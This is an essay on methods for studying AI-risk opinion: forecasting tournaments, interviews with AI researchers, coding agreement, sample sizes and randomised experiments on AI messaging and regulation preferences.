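Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios because even the slow one had robots unloading dishwashers in some homes, which left no lower option for experts who expected less. When the lowest option assumes that much progress, respondents may treat it as the cautious view and shift their other answers upwards. One of the institute's researchers replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The two sides could settle this with a split ballot testing whether adding a scenario with hardly any progress changes the answers.

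### Months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether experts who disagree about a probability move closer together when they exchange reasons. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued in teams, with money for those who persuaded others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the median forecasts for 2100.

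| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median chance of 3%, and superforecasters 0.38%. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument did not materially change either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since they faced no risk of embarrassment from having a forecast for 2100 checked. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near one, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

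A simpler explanation may be that the discussion was poor. Participants who commented on the announcement described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Several months of written comments did not close the gap, but a few days of conversation between people who had read each other's arguments might have done better. The gap may also partly reflect who signed up rather than the effect of expertise, since about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

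The format of the question could also matter more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. These medians differ by a factor of 750,000, while AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight. Experts who have thought about the question for years are probably much harder to sway, as one of the institute's employees argued, but the tournament did not test this.

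By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four tests of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. This is limited evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction, because all four results reflect faster progress in language models than almost anyone expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest for 2023 in which the experts were the group that underestimated progress more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The next round of results is also unlikely to settle much, because the people most and least worried about AI had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts.

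### Forecasts without a track record

The case for trusting experts' probabilities rests on how accurate their forecasts are when they can be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on the first survey in Grace's series, acknowledges that political experts have done worse than crude extrapolation, but argues that progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods and that averages of many forecasts tend to beat individual ones. The tournament partly supports this. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, but the median did not show an advantage over extending the current trend.

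At least some results from Epoch AI's check of forecasts for 2025 are more encouraging. The check covers 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most were early in their careers and worried about AI.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
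| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did fairly well on test scores, even on FrontierMath, where the best score rose about twentyfold in a year. They were much worse at predicting the real-world consequences. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure, and their forecast of public concern was three times too high. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. On two similar questions, they gave the correct outcome 60% and 65%. Their average Brier score across the three was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every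 time. Three questions are far too few to conclude that the forecasters were bad, but they do show that the record so far can demonstrate little skill.

This matters for existential risk, which depends on more than what AI systems can do. A forecaster also has to guess what companies will release, how governments will respond and whether people will notice a danger in time. These are closer to the questions that Epoch's forecasters got wrong. People who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 also predicted test scores about as well as those who expected it later, so predicting test scores well does not show who has the right general picture.

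Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about timelines in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction. They say the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities deserve trust, and recommend using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, as defence planners do with wars they consider unlikely. That is sensible, but governments still need probabilities because they can't prepare equally for everything and have to decide which dangers are too unlikely to spend money on.

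When informed people put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, their answer is good evidence that they don't consider the danger negligible, but poor evidence that the danger is 3% rather than 0.3% or 30%. Comparisons between the same people's answers to the same wording are more reliable. For example, LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow, and a habit of giving high or low numbers would affect both answers and partly cancel out. For the same reason, changes in one panel's forecasts over time are more informative than their level. Organisers who want a better track record should ask more questions about how companies, governments and the public will respond to AI over the next year or two, because forecasters have the most to learn there and can soon find out whether they were wrong.

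## Interviewing the people who build and study AI

In a semi-structured interview, an expert can explain an answer, reject the researcher's definition or raise something the researcher had not thought of. Forecasts and surveys also record experts' views, but the researcher decides in advance what each question means and often which answers are possible. However, few people take part in interviews, and their answers are harder to compare.

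Bo and colleagues combined a survey with interviews, and their results show what each method misses. Survey respondents rated worry about their careers as a small obstacle to research on people, averaging 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 4. But one student in theoretical AI told the interviewers that if she ran human studies, people would think she was doing "'woman' research". Few questionnaires would list that obstacle, and the low average hides how much it matters to her, though her interview can't show how many others are in her position.

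Interviewees can also object to a question. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research group FAR.AI published in 2024, asked 17 AI safety experts what the first human-level AI would look like, defining it as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Experts often called this a dumb definition and answered using one they preferred. In a survey, they would have had to answer the question as written, and the researchers would not have learned of their objection.

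A more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), reports 25 interviews about AI systems that automate AI research. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September 2025 with researchers at frontier AI companies, universities and a few other organisations. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether companies would release such systems or keep them for internal use. One participant expected companies to do some of both, by keeping their best model and using it to train cheaper ones for sale, which a question with only two answers would have missed.

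### Choosing people for range

A sample of 25 people can't represent a profession, so an interviewer does better to look for people who are likely to disagree. Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants by searching for papers on AI tools for research and on the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI designs successively better AI until progress no longer needs people. Eight more came from workshops at two leading AI conferences. The other ten came from personal networks, through earlier participants or contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

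Snowball sampling, in which participants recommend other participants, gets interviewers access to busy people who ignore emails from strangers, but it can keep a study within one circle of acquaintances. Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which helps. But even those people have usually thought about the subject, and a researcher who finds it too silly to discuss is unlikely to be recommended. The circle is also small enough that Krueger, a co-author of the study, was one of FAR.AI's 17 interviewees.

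Vael Gates avoided this problem by selecting most participants at random from submissions to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of whom were selected this way. This method reaches people with no particular interest in AI risk, though only those willing to be interviewed for an hour. It works well for learning how ordinary researchers react to an argument. The sample would include few people at frontier companies, however, so it is a poor way to learn how those companies think about automated research.

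A report should also name the groups it failed to reach. Many of FAR.AI's interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation. The interviewer approached some of the institute's staff, but none were available to respond. *Big Picture AI Safety* states this, so readers know that the criticism is one-sided.

### Writing the topic guide

A topic guide lists the questions and possible follow-ups. Field and colleagues' guide had 14 questions, most of them in three parts. In the first part, participants described how they expected AI to speed up AI research and which milestones would show this was happening. The second was about organisations, including whether companies would release such systems and whether colleagues talked about them. The third covered risks, remedies and "red lines", limits that, if AI crosses them, should trigger a strong response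 from developers or governments.

The order of the questions probably affected the main result. The interview guide placed questions about an intelligence explosion and about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, before any question about risk. Interviewers did not ask until the eleventh question how worried participants were about automated research compared with other AI risks. By then, participants had spent most of the conversation on automated research.

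Interviewers for *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a privacy study of AI developers in Europe, used a safer order, first asking developers which privacy risks they saw and then showing them a prepared list. They also held two pilot interviews to find ambiguous questions. Field and colleagues could have opened by asking which AI risks worried participants most and counted how many named automated research without prompting.

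Freedom to follow up also creates problems. FAR.AI's interviewer often had to push experts to describe a concrete disaster, so some may have described one only because they were pushed. Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments about AI risk whether they would consider working on alignment. Of the 55 people who answered, 13 were potentially interested, but that share would presumably have been lower if Gates had asked everyone. An interview can also change the views it is meant to record. When Gates contacted participants again five to six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

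### Anonymity, recording and the risk of recognition

Field read out a consent script before the first question. Participants could skip questions, and they had 48 hours to change their answers or withdraw. They spoke for themselves, not their employers. Quotations would identify them only by a participant number and a general description of their job and institution. Software transcribed the recordings, and the team replaced names with pseudonyms and made affiliations less specific.

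Even so, a quotation can identify its speaker. The study's table of participants lists only each person's role and type of institution, but an appendix adds one doctoral student's university and one professor's country. Combined with the person's research interests, either detail could narrow the candidates to a handful. Participants could review their quotations before publication, so these two may have agreed to the extra detail. Researchers would still be wise to gather everything a report discloses about each participant, from the text, tables and appendices, and ask whether a colleague would recognise them.

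Strangers with AI search tools may also recognise interviewees. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used such tools to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, even though Anthropic, which released the interviews, had removed some identifying details. (An AI system had conducted the interviews, a method that a later section covers.) *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in the collection and verified 43 matches. In its separate tests on synthetic interviews, most of the people were still recognisable after names and other obvious identifiers had been masked.

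Being recognised can harm interviewees. Li notes that some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the script for its interviews with the general workforce, Anthropic had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Someone told this will reasonably expect to stay anonymous, whatever the consent form allows.

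Protecting participants makes a study harder to check. Field and colleagues promised to delete even the anonymised transcripts when the research was complete, so nobody will be able to sort them again. In Gates's study, 83 of the 97 participants agreed to share anonymised transcripts. *Big Picture AI Safety* quotes many experts by name, which lets readers judge their expertise, but people speaking on the record may be more careful. For interviews with company employees, the best approach is probably to give a few outside researchers supervised access to the transcripts and publish only short quotations.

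### Coding, and whether two people would agree

Researchers code transcripts so that they can compare them. Field read the transcripts and created codes for ideas that recurred, which is called inductive coding. One code, found in ten transcripts, covers the argument that companies will keep their best research systems to themselves because computing power used for customers can't be used for research. For four of the questions, including how serious a risk automated research is, the team used the AI model Claude to sort participants into categories (a later section examines this use of AI). Only one person developed the codes, so the study has no measure of agreement between human coders.

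Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two coders. It could be used, for example, when two people independently read 100 statements about automated research and decide whether each describes such research as a serious risk.

| | Second coder: serious risk | Second coder: not |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: serious risk | 70 | 7 |
| First coder: not | 8 | 15 |

They agree on 85 statements, but they would agree on many even if they had not read them. The first coder applied the code to 77% of statements and the second to 78%. If both had handed it out at random at those rates, they would both have applied it to 0.77 × 0.78, or 60%, and both withheld it from 0.23 × 0.22, or 5%. Chance alone would therefore give 65% agreement. Kappa corrects for this:

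kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that the denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement. These two coders achieved 57% of that improvement.

Whether 0.57 is good enough is a matter of convention. *Detecting and Monitoring Hate Speech in Twitter* calls an average of 0.588 "moderate", following a widely used scale. For *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), four researchers independently coded a subset of interviews and required more than 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for more than two coders. By a similar standard, 0.57 is too low, and the coders in the example should discuss the 15 statements they coded differently, write a clearer definition of "serious risk" and try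 again on new statements.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. If two coders each apply a code to 95 of 100 statements and agree on 92 of the 100, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16. Chance agreement is this high because the formula treats every coding decision as a guess, and two people who guessed "yes" nearly every time would usually agree. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls this an "always guess" model. Real coders rarely guess, so a report should give the raw agreement alongside kappa.

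Researchers who report agreement between coders should also say what the second coder saw. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.62 from two transcripts, but the second coder received passages that the first had already selected. The kappa therefore measures whether two people label a passage the same way, not whether the first coder overlooked passages. The two coders then settled all their differences by discussion, which is sensible as long as the published kappa was calculated beforehand, as theirs was.

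Some qualitative researchers refuse to calculate agreement between readers. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports no agreement scores because such scores "suggest a single truth exists in the data". That objection is fair for interpretations, since two readers may draw different and equally useful lessons from an engineer's account of why her team ignores a risk. But when researchers report that 20 of 25 people hold a view, another reader of the transcripts could get a different count, and the public needs to know how different.

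The abstract and results of Field and colleagues' paper give different pictures of the interviews. The abstract says that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use, but in the results, ten of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this. The abstract also lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but the results list it in only six transcripts, compared with 18 for the worry that automated research amplifies every other AI risk. The figures may rest on different definitions, but a second coder would have needed those definitions in writing, and readers could then have seen them.

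### What "20 of 25" means

The study's best-known finding is that 20 of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. It is tempting to turn this into "80% of AI researchers". Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share could easily have been quite different. The margin-of-error formula used for polls is unreliable for such small samples, and statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead:

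limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 25 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are 61% and 91%.

But the sample was not random, so the interval doesn't apply. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 of them did not take part. The share of all 182 who hold the concern could be anywhere from 11%, if none of those 157 share it, to 97%, if all of them do. The 182 also don't represent AI researchers in general, because the team looked for people who had worked on or thought about automated research, and such people usually consider the subject important.

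The finding still shows that people within the field share the concern about automated research, and participants explained why in the interviews. Eighteen said automated research would amplify other risks, and participants in 17 transcripts feared that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could adapt. The team can accurately report the count as "most of the 25 researchers we interviewed," then describe how it found them.

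Counts need more care when a topic came up in only some interviews. *Big Picture AI Safety* cautions that when some respondents held a view, the rest didn't necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every conversation. Seven of its 17 experts accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Reporting that "only 41% of safety experts believe in AI takeover" would wrongly count the other eight as opponents. A table with separate columns for agreed, disagreed, unclear and not discussed prevents this mistake. It would also be wrong to infer from the six transcripts that mention power concentration that the other 19 participants were unconcerned about it.

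### How many interviews are enough

Interviewers often justify their sample size by saying that they reached saturation, the point at which new interviews add little or nothing. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to a 1967 book by Glaser and Strauss, who stopped collecting data when it no longer helped them develop the categories of the theory they were building. Researchers now use the term more broadly, for almost any interview study.

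The number of interviews needed varies widely. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one study of fairly similar people that reached saturation by the 12th interview, another that reached it at the 17th, and research across several cultures that needed 20 to 40. It also describes a stopping rule in which researchers analyse a first batch of, say, ten interviews, then continue until three more in a row produce no new idea. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) describes claiming saturation without such a rule as the typical error in qualitative work.

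Critics doubt that researchers can establish saturation at all. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* finds no definitive guidance on how to define or measure it, and notes that loosely structured guides and inductive coding may require more interviews. Naqvi and colleagues recommend an alternative called "information power", which bases the sample size on the study's aim, how well the participants suit it and how good the conversations are. This seems a better way to plan, since 12 engineers who have worked on automated research can teach an interviewer more about it than 50 who haven't. But it relies on the researcher's judgement, and readers can more easily check a stopping rule.

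Any stopping rule is most likely to miss rare views. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, simulated interview studies and found that the sample size needed depends more on how likely each idea is to come up than on how many ideas there are. Suppose one researcher in ten knows of a danger that nobody else has noticed. The chance that 13 randomly chosen interviewees all fail to mention it is at least 0.9 to the power of 13, or 25%, and by then the team may already have stopped under the ten-plus-three rule. In the simulations, choosing each interviewee for the new information they were likely to bring required far fewer interviews than random selection.

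Field and colleagues give no rule for when to stop interviewing, but their results give some indication of whether 25 interviews were enough. Several of the milestones they list were each mentioned by only one participant, including the suggestion that AI may be about to accelerate when its abilities become less uneven. When many ideas have come up only once, the next interview will probably add a new one. So 25 interviews were probably too few for a complete list of milestones, though enough to find the main arguments about whether companies will release their systems.

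### Company and university researchers

Field and colleagues report that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. All the company participants said their colleagues regularly discussed the subject. One participant said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

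The interviews suggest three explanations. Company researchers see new systems earlier and have seen past objections turn out to be wrong. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Sceptics added that the companies need investors and so have reason to exaggerate. All three may be true, but the interviews can't show how much each contributes. Following the same people as they move between universities and companies would show whether their views change before or after the move.

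Part of the divide may also be due to seniority. The study compares seven research scientists at frontier companies with nine academics, five of whom were doctoral students. The divide may not extend to industry as a whole. In Field's earlier survey, industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to say that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. That survey asked a different question and was not limited to frontier companies, but its result is a good reason not to describe the divide as "industry against academia".

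Employers can influence answers even when nobody lies. One company researcher praised the company's leaders for being aware of the worries and encouraging staff to think about them. This may well be true, but an employee who thought the opposite had more to lose by saying so, particularly in a small team where colleagues might recognise the quotation. Confidentiality agreements can also limit what employees say. Field and colleagues asked what "organizations" would do with advanced systems, which let employees answer without revealing their own company's plans, but the interviewer couldn't tell whether an answer was inside knowledge or a guess. It helps to ask participants what their answers are based on, and to record every refusal so that silence required by a contract isn't mistaken for a lack of concern.

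Former employees provide a partial check on what current employees say. The four in this study had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was, while current employees mostly thought it was clear. But four is a small sample, and they may have left because they disagreed. Employers can also influence the analysis. In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of 35 IBM developers, all three people who coded the data worked for IBM, so the team developed its codes and themes with co-authors from outside the company.

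## Testing what changes attitudes and behaviour with randomised experiments

Interviews can't show whether working at a frontier AI company makes researchers expect faster progress, because researchers who already expect it may choose to work there. People also choose what they read. If readers of alarming articles about AI are more worried than others, the articles may have caused the worry, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read them. A randomised experiment removes this choice because the researcher decides by chance who reads an article, then compares the answers of people who were assigned to read it with those of people who weren't.

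### Why random assignment shows cause and effect

Each participant has two possible answers, one if she reads the article and one if she doesn't. The article's effect on her is the difference between them. But she can be in only one group, so nobody sees both answers. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a network of social scientists, points out that researchers can still estimate the average effect. EGAP's teaching slides illustrate this with four people. In the version below, the question is whether to pause AI development, with support counted as 1 and opposition as 0.

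| Person | Answer without the article | Answer with it | Effect of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrei | Supports a pause | Supports a pause | None |
| Bamidele | Opposes a pause | Supports a pause | +1 |
| Claire | Opposes a pause | Opposes a pause | None |
| Deepal | Supports a pause | Opposes a pause | −1 |

The average treatment effect is the average answer if everyone read the article minus the average answer if nobody did. Both averages are 0.5 here, so the average effect is zero, even though the article changed the minds of two of the four people. An average effect of zero can therefore result from large individual effects that cancel out.

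In a real study, each person gives only one answer, but random assignment makes each group a fair sample of all the participants. The average answer among those who read the article therefore estimates what the average would have been if all the participants had read it, and the other group's average estimates what it would have been if none had. Apart from chance differences, the groups are also alike in traits that nobody measured, which weighting a poll can't achieve.

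EGAP's *Module 3 Causal Inference* lists two further assumptions. Non-interference means that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's answers, which fails if participants discuss the article with each other. Excludability means that assignment changes answers only through the thing under study. If one group reads an alarming article and the other reads nothing, the difference in their answers could come from the article's alarming content or just from spending ten minutes thinking about AI. Random assignment also doesn't make the participants typical of the public. All the main experiments in this section recruited people through online platforms or panels, so external validity is a separate question for each.

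### How many participants an experiment needs

Two groups formed by chance will always differ a little, and an experiment needs enough people for a real effect to stand out from that luck. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, proposed a rule that is easy to remember:

participants per group = 16 × s² / d²

Here d is the difference the researcher wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Researchers often call d divided by s the effect size, which shortens the rule to 16 divided by the squared effect size. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by convention, requires 16/0.04, or 400 people per group. The slightly different formula in CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* gives 402.

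The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, which corresponds to 1.96 on the normal curve. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as the study's power, which corresponds to 0.84. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the numerator as 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7.

Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample, so an effect of 0.1 needs 1,600 people per group. For percentages, s² is p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two groups' shares. Detecting a rise in support for a pause from 50% to 55% also takes about 1,600 people per group.

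The same rule gives the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect, which is 4/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of people per group. With 100 people per group, this is 0.4, and the study would miss a true effect of 0.2 about seven times in ten. Readers should calculate this minimum whenever a study reports no effect. *Sample Size Justification* lists limited resources as one possible reason for choosing a sample size. That is a fair reason, but researchers who give it should also report which effects the sample could have detected.

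### Many outcomes and preregistration

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons* warns that researchers who run many tests will probably find something "significant" even when nothing is going on. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, gives the formula for N independent tests at the 5% level:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^N

If a study runs 13 independent tests at the 5% threshold and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 49%. With 69 tests it is 97%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 13 outcomes has to pass a threshold of about 0.4%. This also makes real effects harder to find. Less strict methods limit the expected proportion of false positives among the results that pass.

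Readers can judge a correction for multiple tests only if they know how many tests the researchers ran. In a preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, outcomes, exclusion rules and planned analysis before they collect data. They may still explore the data afterwards, but IES recommends separating tests of the central hypotheses from exploratory ones, which can only suggest ideas for later studies.

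### Human-like language about AI

Critics worry that phrases such as "the model thinks" give people a false picture of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' views. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant read three articles, seven or eight pages in all. Two hundred read about large language models in human-like terms, and another 200 read the same content in plainer terms, such as "exhibit patterns" instead of "behave in ways". Another 400 read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, in one of the same two styles.

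Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how much safety testing can achieve and whether AI is good for society. The experiment did not measure support for regulation, though the questions on safety testing come closest to it.

None of the 13 outcomes differed significantly between the human-like and plain versions. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, so Hou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results for 12 of the 13 outcomes were more than three times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the hypothesis of an effect.

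A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers would expect if there were one. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect of an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. On that assumption, 17 of the 26 separate comparisons for language models and recommendation systems favoured no effect by at least three to one. When they assumed effects half as large, only five did. They call the results "generally consistent", which is true of their direction but not their strength. The experiment is good evidence that a single reading has no large effect, but it only weakly rules out a small one. The rule of 16 leads to a similar conclusion, since about 360 people per combined group can reliably detect effects down to 0.21 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.1, Hou and colleagues would have had to pay 3,200 people $16.50 each, or $52,800 in total.

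They also dropped 85 people who answered fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly. Among those who read about language models, this removed 25 from the human-like group and 38 from the plain group. Because the reading test came after assignment, the text could affect who stayed in the sample, which can undo the balance that random assignment creates. Even before reading, the people who remained in the human-like group rated AI's impact on society at 2.20, compared with 1.84 in the plain group. This gap may be chance, and comparing changes in each person's answers largely removes it. A reading test before assignment would have avoided the problem.

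Hou and colleagues had the last 100 participants read about catastrophic risks, to check whether one reading session can change views at all. Afterwards, these participants' rating of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers, which is not enough to isolate the effect of reading. For example, the statements about loss of control were more extreme after the reading than before it. One earlier statement was that AI can influence people's opinions, while a later one was that humans may become unable to turn AI off. Agreement with these statements fell by 0.14 points, which could wrongly suggest that the alarming articles had reassured people.

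Agreement fell much further among people who answered the same questions after reading neutral articles, by 0.35 points in the language model groups and 0.72 in the recommendation system groups. Readers of the alarming articles ended up 0.2 to 0.6 points more worried about losing control than readers of the neutral ones. If Hou and colleagues filled all five groups at the same time, this is the randomised comparison, and it reverses the direction of the result. A Harvard audience study covered in the next section had no control group, so its result can't be corrected in this way.

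### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, while other groups read about immediate risks, read about benefits or read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

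The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
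|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Distraction should lower these ratings, but six of the seven rose. The exception, the rating of impact, fell, with a p-value that was below 0.05 before adjustment for multiple testing and 0.051 after it. Adjusting was the right decision, because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments and could expect three or four false positives even if every hypothesis was wrong. But a p-value of 0.051 does not prove that there was no effect. The third experiment, in which 4,800 Americans rated impact again, provides better evidence. The 95% confidence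 interval, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in the second experiment.

The results of the two experiments may differ for a reason other than chance. Half the participants in the second were British, and every participant rated one randomly chosen statement per category instead of all of them. Running the third experiment in Britain would help show whether nationality matters. Until then, the title's claim that these narratives "do not distract" is slightly too strong. The results section has better wording, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

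Even a perfect null result would not settle the dispute, because critics mostly fear that journalists, legislators and funders will spend limited time and money on the wrong problem. Ratings don't capture this trade-off, since a participant can give both dangers ten out of ten. An experiment closer to the critics' claim would give participants a fixed budget to divide between the two. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings and offer a petition in their earlier experiments, but their published test of distraction uses ratings.

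Campaigners want to know what kind of warning moves people most. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommends talking about nearby harms such as lost jobs. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a message about jobs could mobilise more people even if a message about extinction does not reduce concern about jobs. But if each respondent saw one message, then even with only two messages to compare, a sample of that size could reliably detect only differences of 0.17 standard deviations or more.

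### Choosing between regulations

People asked about one aim of AI policy at a time tend to call most of them important. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between packages whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Every proposal combined three features:

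- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation
- either governments or technology firms would develop it
- it would apply either nationally or internationally.

This makes eight possible proposals. Respondents saw two different ones at a time, chose one, and rated both from 1 to 7.

Because the features vary independently, safety proposals are just as likely as innovation proposals to involve governments or apply internationally. If respondents choose safety proposals more often, the reason must be the proposals' purpose. Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of 12 points. The gaps favouring government involvement and international rules were only about 3 points each.

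These gaps are the features' weights and can be added because Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign that features reinforce each other. A safety proposal with both less popular features should win about 53% of its comparisons (50 + 6 − 1.5 − 1.5), and an innovation proposal with both popular features about 47%. Safety therefore affects the average choice more than the other two features combined.

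The 12-point gap understates how strongly people prefer safety, because in three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen safety over innovation about 60% of the time.

Respondents also chose the first proposal in 55.8% of pairs, so being listed first helped a proposal about as much as promising safety did. This habit doesn't bias the estimates, because the order was random and safety and innovation proposals came first equally often, but it suggests that many people chose without much thought. Only 61% passed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among them, as one would expect if careless answers add noise.

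The preference for governments over firms is less certain. It was 4 points stronger in the second block of questions than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the overall gap was about 3 points, respondents must have had almost no preference in the first block, and they may have formed one while taking the survey.

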